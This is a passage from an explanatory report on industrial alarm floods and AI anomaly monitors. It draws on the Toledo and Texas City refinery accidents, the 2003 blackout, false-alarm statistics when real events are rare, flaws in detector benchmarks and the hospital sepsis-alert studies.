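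ISA accepted the recommendation. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), ISA sent a plan and a timetable, and on 13 May 2025 the board gave the recommendation the status "open" with an acceptable response. ISA had already announced in late 2022 that its committee would start on the next version of the standard in 2023. No revised standard had appeared by mid-2026. ANSI's online store still listed ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) as the most recent edition in July, and CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* showed no change for ISA in the autumn.

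The refinery, now run by Ohio Refining Company, acted faster. The company's new alarm policy, issued in June 2023, again measured floods by their share of each month. CSB asked it to adopt EEMUA's guidance for upsets and to stop relying on a single monthly average. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company now analyses floods daily as well as monthly and lists every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. Its process control team reviews each entry and decides what to change. The company also reviewed the alarms on the crude unit's console. CSB says this significantly improved their performance but gives no figures. CSB closed the recommendation in December 2024.

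CSB made three other recommendations to the company. In May 2025 it closed two of them, one on planning for abnormal situations (Messer, 2025, *Board Action Report*) and one on employees' authority to stop unsafe work (a second Messer memo from the same day). The third asks for engineered safeguards against overfilling that do not rely solely on people. In its *Status Change Summary* (2024), CSB commends the work on the vessels most closely linked to the accident but keeps this recommendation open until the company has dealt with the rest of the refinery. These safeguards may matter more to an operator in an alarm flood than any alarm target, because a vessel that shuts off its own feed does not need the operator to respond within seven minutes.

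### What to measure for an AI monitor

Toledo had no AI monitor, but a vendor's claim that its software produces "five alerts a day" is also an average and can hide a bad day in the same way. Suppose a monitor issues three alerts on each of 29 days and 60 on the day of an upset, 50 of them within 10 minutes. It averages just under five alerts a day for the month, but in those 10 minutes one operator receives five times the guideline number of alarms, on top of the plant's ordinary alarms.

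A company should therefore first ask for the number of notices per operator in the worst 10 minutes of each day. The count should include both ordinary alarms and AI alerts, but not alerts that go to an engineer's queue. An alert that needs two minutes could fairly count as four or five alarms.

The second is the load that the monitor adds during upsets. A percentage of the total can be misleading here. In January, a monitor that added 10% to the Toledo console's alarms would have produced one alert every two hours. In the 75 minutes before the fire, when the console received 765 alarms, the same 10% would have meant about 10 alerts every 10 minutes, enough to reach the guideline's limit without any other alarms. If the company removes some ordinary alarms because the monitor covers them, it can subtract those alarms from the added load.

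A company can estimate the alert load during an upset before it connects the monitor to the control room. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests testing proposed alarm changes against the past month or year to see how they would have changed the record. For an AI monitor, engineers would replay the sensor readings from past upsets and count the alerts. They need to leave those upsets out of the training data, because the model may otherwise learn to treat them as normal and produce too few alerts in the replay. A replay cannot show how operators would have reacted, and a plant with few recorded upsets will get only a rough estimate.

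A monitor that puts little load on operators may still be useless if nobody acts on its alerts. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, a review of alarm measures, found that most standards and guidelines cover the load on operators, and only a small fraction address what operators do. The third figure for an AI monitor is therefore the share of its alerts that lead to action, such as starting a standby pump or sending a technician. Acknowledging an alert should not count. This share differs from precision because an alert can correctly identify a change that needs no response.

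If operators act on only a small share of alerts during quiet weeks, that suggests the alerts aren't useful to them. During a flood, a small share may only mean that operators had no time to act, so engineers should calculate the share separately for the two conditions. They should also check a sample of the actions, because an operator who trusts a wrong alert may make an unnecessary change to the plant, which would raise the share.

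The last figure is repeats per event, the number of alerts divided by the number of separate events behind them. For the electrical fault that set off 30 of the water company's detectors, that is 30. At Toledo, six alarms accounted for almost half of all alarm soundings in the last 75 minutes, so repetition can make up a large part of a flood. Software can count the alerts, but someone who understands the process has to decide afterwards which ones had the same cause.

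No published target was written for these four figures, so a company has to set its own limits, preferably from the records of its worst days. It also needs to know which real faults the monitor missed, because raising the alert threshold would improve the load figures even if it made the monitor miss more faults.

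## Missing, misleading and standing alarms

Alarm rates count only the alarms that sound, so a control room can score well because its alarms have stopped working. A short alarm list usually means that the plant is running normally, but it can also mean that something is wrong with the alarms or with the instruments behind them. On a town's water tank, this could happen in three ways:

- A missing alarm fails to sound when it should. The tank overflows, but the switch near the top has jammed.
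- A standing alarm has sounded, but has stayed active for so long that it tells the operator nothing new. If the high-level alarm comes on every night as the tank fills, it looks the same on the night the tank overflows.
- A misleading instrument gives a plausible but wrong reading. If the level gauge sticks at 80%, an alarm set at 90% will never sound, although nothing is wrong with the alarm.

Missing, misleading and standing alarms all contributed to the explosion on 23 March 2005 at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which had no AI monitor. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

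### The alarm that stayed on

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the accident began when staff restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, but liquid normally filled only the bottom few feet. A level transmitter covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet and displayed the level as a percentage of that span. It triggered a high-level alarm at 72%, or 7.6 feet. An independently wired backup switch should have triggered a second alarm at 7.9 feet, or about 78%.

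A night-shift operator began filling the tower at 2.15 a.m., and the first alarm sounded at 3.09. The second never sounded, although the operator kept filling until the transmitter read 99%. The CSB later calculated that the liquid had reached 13 feet, about four feet above the highest point the transmitter could measure. Nobody noticed that the second alarm had not sounded, so it was not reported.

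The startup procedure called for a level of 50%, but operators routinely went higher because the level often swung up and down during a startup. If it dropped too far, the furnace that heated the liquid could shut down or suffer damage. Computer records cover 19 startups over five years, including the last one. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The high-level alarm came on 65 times and was active for more than 50 hours in all. The low-level alarm came on nine times, for about five hours.

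Operators had therefore learned to expect the high-level alarm during a startup. On 23 March it stayed active for more than ten hours, until the explosion. The day operator remembered seeing that the night shift had already acknowledged it. The alarm was correct throughout, since the liquid never fell below 7.6 feet, but it gave the same indication at 13 feet as at 158 feet.

The usual 24-hour threshold for counting standing alarms would have missed this one. A company would be more likely to find such alarms if it also added up how long each one was active during every startup. At Texas City, the 50 hours would have shown either that the limit was wrong for startups or that operators were routinely exceeding a limit that mattered.

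### A falling reading in a filling tower

The day shift resumed the startup at 9.51 a.m. After a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the operator closed the valve that let heavy liquid out of the bottom of the tower. About 20,000 barrels a day flowed in, and for three hours little or nothing flowed out. The transmitter showed the level going down:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level it implied | Actual level |
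|---|---|---|---|
| 11.16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11.50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12.42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1.04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The transmitter calculated the level from the upward push of the liquid on a weight hanging inside a chamber. This push grows as liquid rises around the weight, but once the weight is fully covered, the push depends only on the liquid's density. Liquid becomes less dense as it heats up, so the reading fell.

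In CSB's tests, the submerged transmitter read 100% in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The push is proportional to density, so for a hotter, lighter liquid:

reading ≈ 100% × (specific gravity ÷ 0.705)

When the tower overflowed, the temperature at the bottom was 300°F (149°C), and the liquid's specific gravity was about 0.55. That gives a reading of 78%, exactly what the operator saw. By then the transmitter was in effect measuring temperature. Technicians had no correct density to calibrate it with, because its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid.

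The operator had little reason to doubt the reading, since the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. The silent second alarm also seemed to confirm that the level had fallen. The operations staff didn't know the level at which that alarm should sound, so they couldn't tell that it should have been on since the night. The remaining check was a sight glass, a window for seeing the level directly, but for years it had been too dirty to read.

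A working second alarm might not have prevented the accident. Its limit was only about four inches above the first alarm's, so it would have sounded during the night and probably become another standing alarm. But it would have stayed on during the day, when the operator was in fact reassured by its silence.

At 12.41 p.m. the rising liquid compressed the gas above it and pushed up the pressure. The crew put this down to overheating, which had happened in earlier startups. The operator began opening the outlet valve a minute later, and liquid started to leave at 12.59, but the tower's contents were still expanding as they heated. At 1.14 liquid spilled over the top into a pipe leading to the relief valves, which released it into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm failed too. The operator noticed that it hadn't sounded and went on treating the problem as trapped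 gas. Liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour exploded at 1.20.04.

The alarm flood at Texas City came too late to have caused the accident, although people often describe it as an alarm-flood accident. The control system recorded hundreds of alarms at 1.20.04 p.m., and CSB takes them to mark the explosion. Reducing the number of alarms would not have helped the operator notice that the tower was filling up.

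The instruments were only part of the problem. The operator was running three units alone, had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and had no experienced supervisor after 10.47 a.m. The tower had no automatic high-level shut-off. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's March 2025 digest, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, gives overflowing vessels as an example of a failure that companies need to stop repeating. A vessel also overflowed in the later Toledo accident.

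### What an AI monitor could have done

CSB did not consider whether an AI monitor would have helped, so the answer here is inferred from its data. The most promising check is a material balance, which compares the flow into the tower with the flow out. The control system did not calculate one, and it displayed the two flows on separate screens. After Milford Haven, HSE had recommended adding material balances to such displays.

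One of the flow readings was wrong. With the outlet valve closed, the flow meter still showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower. The balance would have revealed the problem anyway. In gallons, about 35,000 an hour were entering and 7,200 appeared to be leaving. The tower held about 910 gallons per foot of height, so:

rise in level ≈ (35,000 − 7,200) ÷ 910 ≈ 31 feet an hour

A monitor that started from the roughly nine feet the transmitter showed at 9.51 would have estimated a level of about 52 feet by 11.16. The true level by then was 67 feet, and the display showed less than nine. Even with the faulty flow meter, someone could have learned two hours before the explosion that the level reading made no sense.

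The check doesn't require machine learning, but it would need some tolerance because some of the feed fills pipes and other equipment early in a startup. The calculation also has to include every outlet, since the lighter product leaves through the top of the tower.

A monitor that learned from past startups could have done worse than this simple calculation. In most of the recorded startups, liquid had risen past the top of the transmitter's range. From those records, the model would have learned that feed can keep flowing in while the level reading stays below 100%, which is the pattern it needed to detect. A standing high-level alarm would also have looked normal. Only one of the 19 startups kept both level and pressure within their limits, so a model trained on all 19 might have given that correctly run startup its highest anomaly score.

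The liquid rose higher in the last startup than in any earlier one. But no working instrument measured that height, so a model could have detected the difference only indirectly, perhaps from how long the outlet stayed closed. Whether that would have stood out depends on how long operators had kept it closed in earlier startups.

Engineers could exclude startups that broke the limits from the training data, but at Texas City that would have left a single example. Training only on steady running would make almost every startup look unusual. For rare operations such as startups, it is safer to take the limits from the procedure and physical calculations, and to use a learned model only where there are enough good records.

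The operator would also have needed a reason to believe the alert. He or she would have weighed an anomaly score alone against a plausible level reading, a silent backup alarm and years of experience. A message that the tower had taken in about 660 barrels more than it released in the past hour would have been easier to act on, because the operator knew that the outlet valve was shut.

### When the alarm software stopped

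At Texas City, individual instruments failed while the alarm system kept running. In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, the alarm software itself stopped without the operators knowing. According to CBS News' *Anatomy Of A Blackout*, 50 million people lost power in eight US states and parts of Canada.

The failure occurred at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company whose alarm software used no AI. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the fault was in a program with four million lines of code. The official US-Canadian investigation found that the last valid alarm arrived at 2.14 p.m. Soon afterwards, the program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it.

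The backup arrangements then made the situation harder to understand. When the main server failed at 2.41, a second server took over its programs, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The second server failed 13 minutes later. Each failure triggered an automatic page to the company's computer staff, who had restarted the main server by 3.08. The diagnostics showed every program running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem and did not check with the operators whether alarms were arriving. The alarm program was still stalled, and the staff first heard about the missing alarms from an operator at 3.42, nearly an hour and a half after the last alarm.

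Three major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and shut down in that time, at 3.05, 3.32 and 3.41. The operators had other evidence of trouble. A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned at 2.32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 3.19 with confirmation from its equipment. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. Some chart recorders kept running, but while the servers were down they drew a flat line at the last value received, which could be mistaken for a steady grid.

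Most of the control system was still collecting accurate data. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays by hand, sent staff to substations and taken the phone calls more seriously. The investigators' simulations suggest that this could have mattered, because cutting 500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 3.41 would have kept an important line, Sammis-Star, in service. The cut might not have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the body that oversaw the grid's reliability, looks for the blackout's causes in what went wrong before Sammis-Star failed.

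Even with working alarms, the operators might not have made such a decision, because they had no simulator training for emergencies. NERC also rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. For the alarm software, the relevant decision was to run a control room without a system to alert operators when their alarms stopped working.

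### Detecting a dead monitor

The usual remedy for a silent failure is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals. A timer raises an alarm if the signal stops. The timer should run on separate equipment, since a crashed computer can't raise an alarm.

A heartbeat is more useful if it sends a harmless test condition through the whole system and checks that the resulting alarm reaches the operator's console. At FirstEnergy, a signal meaning only "the program is running" would probably have looked healthy after the restart at 3.08, just as the diagnostics did. If FirstEnergy had run the full test every minute and allowed for two or three missed signals, the operators could have known about the failure within minutes.

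An AI monitor needs the same kind of test. Its software can keep running while its data feed is frozen, and the constant readings may produce a low anomaly score. Engineers can regularly feed the monitor a short recording of a known fault that was kept out of its training data, label the recording as a test, and check that the monitor produces an alert.

News of a failed heartbeat also has to reach the right person. FirstEnergy's computer staff received the automatic pages, but the operators needed to change how they worked. Losing a monitor that operators depend on meets the definition of an alarm if the company has decided on a response, such as checking certain screens every five minutes until the monitor is back.

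The operator's display should also distinguish between finding nothing wrong and being unable to judge. A green light that covers both would repeat the problem of the flat chart lines. For an AI monitor, the display could show:

- the time of the last complete set of readings
- any sensors that are missing or that the monitor has stopped trusting
- whether the plant is in a state that the training data covered
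- the time and result of the last test.

With such a display, a monitor trained on steady operation at Texas City would have shown "unable to judge: startup" all morning. The message would not have revealed the rising liquid, but it would have kept operators from taking the absence of alarms as a sign that the tower was safe.

### Checking sensors against each other

A heartbeat cannot detect a wrong reading that arrives on time. To catch one, the monitor has to compare the sensor with something else that should agree with it. At Texas City, there were two disagreements of this kind before the day shift resumed the startup. During the night, the transmitter read 99% but a switch set at about 78% did not go off, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Later, the flow meter showed more than 4,000 barrels a day passing through the outlet valve while the valve was closed. Two simple rules could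 have detected both problems hours before the explosion, without anyone knowing which instrument was at fault.

Cross-checks work best when the instruments measure different things. A second transmitter of the same type, with the same wrong calibration, would have agreed with the first. CSB mentions pressure sensors in the lower part of the tower as an alternative. By a rough calculation, 158 feet of this liquid adds about 40 pounds per square inch at the bottom, while eight feet adds about two. Hot liquid would have made the pressure reading somewhat low, but by much less than the difference between those two figures.

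Instruments that look independent can also share a maintenance problem. At Texas City, leaking isolation valves had prevented technicians from repairing the transmitter, the backup switch and probably the sight glass. Staff replaced the valves for the transmitter and the sight glass during the shutdown, but put off repairing the transmitter until after the startup. An AI monitor that relied on that transmitter would have received the same faulty readings as the operator.

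### Testing the whole alarm

Technicians tested the alarm on the Texas City blowdown drum every six months, yet it failed when liquid filled the drum. The alarm depended on a float that should have risen with the liquid. Technicians usually tested it by pushing the float up with a metal rod, which showed only that the switch and wiring worked. After the accident, investigators found that the float had a hole in it and was full of liquid, so it probably couldn't float. The manufacturer recommended testing the alarm by raising the liquid level, which would have revealed the defect.

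How long an alarm stays broken also depends on how often it is tested. If it can fail at any time and only a test reveals the failure, it stays broken on average for half the interval between tests, plus repair time. With tests every six months, that is about three months. If the test can't detect the defect, testing more often doesn't help, and the alarm stays broken until someone needs it.

Tests also depend on staff having time to run them and repair the faults they find. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because the unit was starting up, then signed the checks off as complete. Staff had reported the backup level alarm as faulty several times in the previous two years. Maintenance records showed the jobs as closed, but workers said they had never completed the repairs.

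Testing an AI monitor with recorded faults can give engineers false confidence, as the metal rod did with the float, because it checks the software and the display but bypasses the sensor. For a full test on the town's water pump, a technician could isolate the pressure sensor from the main, lower the pressure at the sensor by a known amount and check that the right finding appears on the operator's screen. The company should repeat the test after it replaces a sensor or retrains the model, since either change can stop the monitor from detecting a fault it used to catch.

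## False alarms when real events are rare

Serious faults are so rare that a detector can be right about 99.9% of readings and still fill the operator's screen with false alerts.

### Five measures of a detector

Suppose that engineers at the water company compare a few months of AI alerts with the burst pipes and failed pumps that crews actually found. Five measures describe the monitor's performance:

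- The base rate is how often the real event occurs, whatever the detector does.
- The false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the false-positive rate, is the share of normal readings that set off an alert.
- The miss rate is the share of real events that set off no alert. A monitor that detects 95% of events has a miss rate of 5%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a real event.
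- Detection delay is the time from the start of the event to the alert.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of normal readings, which may be in the millions. The share of alerts that are false is the number of false alerts divided by the number of all alerts. If real events are rare enough, a monitor can have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% even though more than 99.9% of its alerts are false.

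Detection delay reduces the time an operator has to respond. If a burst main will cut off a district after 20 minutes and a crew needs 15 minutes to close the right valve, an alert 10 minutes into the burst is correct but too late. Waiting for several high scores in a row before alerting reduces false alerts but lengthens the delay.

### One real event a week

Suppose the company monitors 500 signals and the software scores each one once a minute, producing 720,000 scores a day. If 0.1% of the normal scores exceed the threshold and each of these triggers one alert, the operator gets 720 false alerts a day, or five every 10 minutes, on top of any ordinary alarms. The usual target for normal running is an average of only one or two alarms every 10 minutes.

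Now suppose that one real event happens each week and that the monitor detects 95% of such events, with one alert for each. In an average week it produces 5,040 false alerts and 0.95 real ones:

precision = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 5,040) ≈ 1 in 5,300

The monitor still classifies 99.9% of the scores correctly. A monitor that never alerted would be even more accurate, since it would be wrong only about the weekly event. Accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a monitor when events are rare.

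To limit false alerts to one per 12-hour shift, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 2.8 in a million. Even then, only about 6% of the alerts would be real. Combining the signals into a single score, as the autoencoder tested by Villarreal and colleagues did, has a similar effect because the software makes far fewer decisions:

| Monitor | False-positive rate | False alerts a week | Precision |
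|---|---|---|---|
| 500 separate scores a minute | 0.1% | 5,040 | 0.02% |
| 500 separate scores a minute | 2.8 in a million | 14 | 6% |
| One combined score a minute | 0.1% | 10 | 9% |

Catching more real events would barely improve precision. If the first monitor in the table caught every event, its precision would rise from 1 in 5,300 to 1 in 5,000. Halving its false-positive rate would double its precision.

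A rate of 2.8 in a million is also hard to verify. It allows each signal one false alert about every 250 days, so an engineer would need years of normal readings to check the threshold for a single signal.

Counting every high score as a separate alert may overstate the load. Unusual readings tend to last, and software can group a run of high scores into one alert. If runs lasted 20 minutes on average, the 720 daily alerts would become 36. About 1 alert in 270 would then be real, which is much better but still poor.

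The argument goes back to Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d is the share of real events detected and f is the false-positive rate. With b = 0.00002, a detector that catches 70% of intrusive records needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 58%. Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve this.

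When events are this rare, a monitor that never alerts is correct nearly all the time, even if it can't detect anything. Months without an alert are therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate, and a company has to measure that rate by testing the monitor on known faults.

### When an alert is worth its cost

A precision of 6% may be acceptable if the event is a burst main and checking takes a minute. Decision theory offers a rule for weighing the two. Let p be the probability that the event is real, C_miss the cost of missing it and C_false the cost of a false alert. Staying silent costs p × C_miss on average, and alerting costs (1 − p) × C_false. Escalation is cheaper when

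p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to alerts in security operations centres, where analysts watch for cyberattacks. The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 10% of the findings rated at 10% turn out to be real. An anomaly score has to be converted into such a probability first, and a company with one real event a week will need a long time to collect enough cases to do that.

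Suppose a false alert costs £50 of the operator's time and a missed event costs £50,000. Minimising expected cost then means escalating any finding with a probability above 0.1%. A finding just above that threshold will be false about 999 times in 1,000. Escalating it seems sensible when there is only one signal, but 500 signals may produce a great many false alerts.

The rule fails here because it treats C_false as fixed. Suppose 20 alarms arrive when the operator has time to answer only 10. If the operator picks at random, each alarm has a 50% chance of being answered. One extra false alert lowers that chance to 10 in 21, or about 48%, so the operator answers about half an alarm fewer, on average, among the original 20. If answering one of those alarms prevents £10,000 of damage on average, the false alert now costs about £4,800, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to almost 9%.

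Even that threshold is too low, because the operator may never reach the new alert, and a correct alert displaces other alarms just as a false one does. Allowing for both raises the threshold to about 20%. That figure rests on invented sums of money, but the threshold is still higher during an upset than on a quiet night, so an alert worth sending on a quiet night may do harm during an upset.

An engineer who sets the threshold for one signal can't tell how much its false alarms will burden the operator, because that depends on everything else the operator receives. The company therefore has to set the thresholds for all of an operator's signals together.

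### Fixed thresholds and alert budgets

One approach is to start from the number of alerts that people can handle. *Partial VOROS* (2025), which uses hospital alerts as an example, requires that true and false alerts together not exceed staff capacity.

*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) shows how best to use a limited capacity for alerts. The software calculates how much more likely each reading would be during a real event than in normal operation. It then selects the readings with the highest ratios, setting the cut-off so that they just fill the capacity. No other rule within the same limit detects more of the events. However, the rule limits only the overall share of readings selected, so all the alerts could still arrive in the same ten minutes.

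A control room needs a limit on AI alerts over short periods, such as two in 10 minutes. But if the monitor always sends the two highest-scoring alerts in each period, it will send false alerts when nothing is wrong, whereas a fixed threshold can leave the operator undisturbed. The monitor therefore also needs a minimum score for sending an alert.

The two approaches differ more during an upset. In the electrical fault described earlier, the operator gets 30 alerts with a fixed threshold, all of them correct, and two with the budget. Those two have the highest scores because their readings are the most unusual, but they may be for low pressures at the far end of the network, which wouldn't help the operator identify the failed power supply. If a second, unrelated fault begins at the same time, the operator may get no alert about it.

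A budget thus prevents a flood of alerts but hides the findings it leaves out, though a fixed threshold also loses alerts once people run out of time. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes how, when a bank's fixed threshold is too low for current conditions, alerts exceed the processing capacity and the system drops some about actual fraud. The dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of capacity. A budget at least lets the company choose what to drop. It works better if the ranking reflects possible harm as well as unusualness, and if the operator can open a list of the findings left out.

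Budgets are easiest to apply to work that can wait. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the French electricity company EDF that checks the next day's production forecasts. It compares each forecast, a series of 48 half-hourly values, with three years of history and emails only the highest-ranked anomalies to experts in a daily report. The software can rank a whole day's forecasts together before anyone reads them, but a control room monitor has to handle each alert as it arrives, even though a more serious one might follow five minutes later.

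### How researchers test detectors

Companies choosing a detector will find hundreds of published test results, many of them from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT). SWaT is a small but realistic treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, with six stages that include chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. *PhaseNet++* (2026) explains that researchers usually train a detector on recordings of normal operation and test it on recordings that contain deliberate attacks.

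Attacks are far more common in these recordings than in a working plant. In one processed version of the SWaT test data, about 12% of readings (5,493 of 44,986) belong to attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attack readings and has a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 93% on this data, but only about 9% in a plant with one ten-minute event a week.

The scoring method can flatter a detector much more. Many papers report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of real anomalies detected:

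F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For years, researchers commonly calculated the F1 score after a step called point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them. The reasoning is that one alert may be enough for a person to respond. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85, even though the detector's output is the same.

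Random guessing shows how serious the problem is. Imagine a "detector" that ignores the plant and flags one reading in 1,000 at random. An hour-long attack recorded every second has 3,600 readings, so the chance of flagging at least one is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

With point adjustment, the random detector gets full credit for 97% of such attacks. If attacks make up 12% of the data, its F1 score is about 0.98.

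Point adjustment also does not penalize late detection, since a flag in the last second of an hour-long attack counts as much as one in the first. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) reviews scores that partly correct this. One counts an attack as detected only if the detector flags it within a set number of readings from the start. For a control room, that number should be based on how much time the operator needs to respond.

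Researchers have since introduced other scores. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors could still do well on them, using six general collections of time series. A single random attempt rarely scored close to the best real detector. When Lyu kept the best of several random attempts, as a researcher might by reporting only the most successful run, some scores still separated random detectors from the best real one much better than others did.

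On the main collection, the best of 41 random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector on at least 60% of the series, when judged by scores based on the area under the ROC curve (AUC). In its basic form, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. On scores based on ordinary precision and recall, counted reading by reading, the best random attempt came that close on at most 10% of the series. A random detector's precision can't rise far above the base rate, so picking the best attempt gains little. On affiliation-F1, a more lenient score that uses its own versions of precision and recall, the best random attempt came that close on 98% of the series. Buyers should therefore ask for reading-by-reading precision and recall without point adjustment, and for the number of runs behind the result.

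They should also ask where else the detector has worked. In *SoK*, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) reviewed 609 papers on detecting intrusions in industrial systems and found that researchers tested on an average of only 1.3 datasets.

### Results on real equipment

Good results on a simulator seem to be a poor guide to performance on real equipment. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested detectors on data from pilot-scale distillation plants. According to a summary by Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, average scores were far below those that researchers commonly publish for a simulated chemical plant, and no method was consistently best.

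Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, then compared 11 detectors at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds. The test used recordings from the same simulated chemical plant and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added artificial disturbances to both, such as a drifting sensor or old readings replayed in place of new ones.

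For most disturbances, at least one traditional statistical method flagged essentially all the affected readings on both the simulator and the real loop. But for an artificial oscillation in flow, the share flagged fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the real loop. The two neural networks did worse. The better one flagged every reading affected by sensor drift on the simulator but only 10% on the real loop, where neither network flagged more than 12% of the affected readings for any disturbance. No detector caught the replayed readings on either system.

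A detector that flags 12% of the readings may still reveal the disturbance, since one alert can be enough. The comparison also provides little evidence about startups and shutdowns, because the real loop ran steadily almost always. Blakely expects neural networks might do better than the statistical methods when a plant is changing state.

One detector in the test looked for sudden changes in the readings. When a disturbance froze a sensor at a fixed value, this detector rated the sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because healthy readings always vary a little. Other detectors, which compared readings with their normal levels, found the fault easily. Running several detectors therefore helps most when they look for different things. Ordinary alarm limits produced no false alarms, but they missed nearly all disturbances except the most severe.

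Blakely set the thresholds on the same data used to train the detectors, so the rate of three false alarms a day might not hold on new data. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took the prediction errors of five published detectors on SWaT and set a threshold that only 1% of the normal training readings exceeded. On normal readings from the test period, one detector's errors exceeded the threshold 1.3% of the time, and the other four exceeded it between 78% and 80% of the time. At one score a minute, a 78% rate would mean more than 1,100 false alerts a day, compared with 14 at 1%.

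The researchers used the same measure for all five detectors, so these figures don't describe the alarms each detector's own scoring would have produced. They do show that the detectors' baseline for normal operation went out of date between the two recordings.

Relearning what is normal from recent data can fix this, but it can also make a detector miss real attacks. Regularly updating one detector from a 12-hour window cut its false-positive rate to 1.3%, but it then caught only 35% of the attack readings. One attack in the recording lasted ten hours, long enough for the software to start learning it as normal. The software could learn a slow leak in a plant as normal in the same way.

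A monitor that ranks attacks better won't necessarily produce the expected number of alerts either. On another industrial test system, Shi and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same detector's errors, with both thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The method that ranked attacks better caught 72% of attack readings, but its actual false-positive rate was 2.19%. The other method caught 38%, with a false-positive rate of 0.51%. A company can count the alerts its monitor actually produces by running it for several months without showing them to operators.

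### A sepsis alert in hospitals

Hospitals use predictive alerts to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which makes software for patient records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model detected only 33% of cases at its standard threshold, with a precision of 12%.

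Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It calculates a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was higher than the old version's at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

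There were still many false alerts. With thresholds set to detect 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged went on to develop sepsis. If every score above the threshold had counted as a separate alert, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The health system with the highest AUC had a precision of 20%, while another with a lower AUC reached 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

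These thresholds left 40% of cases undetected. The true share was higher because the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, since the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without one. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the cases. If those cases are counted as misses, the model flagged at most about 42% of cases there in advance. Alerts typically came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system.

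The score threshold needed to detect 60% of events also varied, from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore have received far more alerts or missed far more events than it expected.

A later preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), reports on a silent trial at three hospitals near Boston, where staff did not see the alerts. Judged once per patient, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and produced six false alerts for every true one. It gave no advance alert for 38% of the cases. When each prediction was judged separately, as staff would experience it, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. These hospitals used a version not adjusted to their own patients, which may explain some of the gap with Wong's results.

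Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alert. The AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, probably because patients who develop sepsis often set off an early alert, and muting then hides the alerts just before they become ill.

Neither study measured whether the alerts helped patients survive. About 3% of the hospitals' patients developed sepsis, whereas most industrial monitors watch for less common events. The rarer the events, the lower a monitor's false-positive rate must be to match the sepsis model's precision.

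## How false alarms change what operators believe

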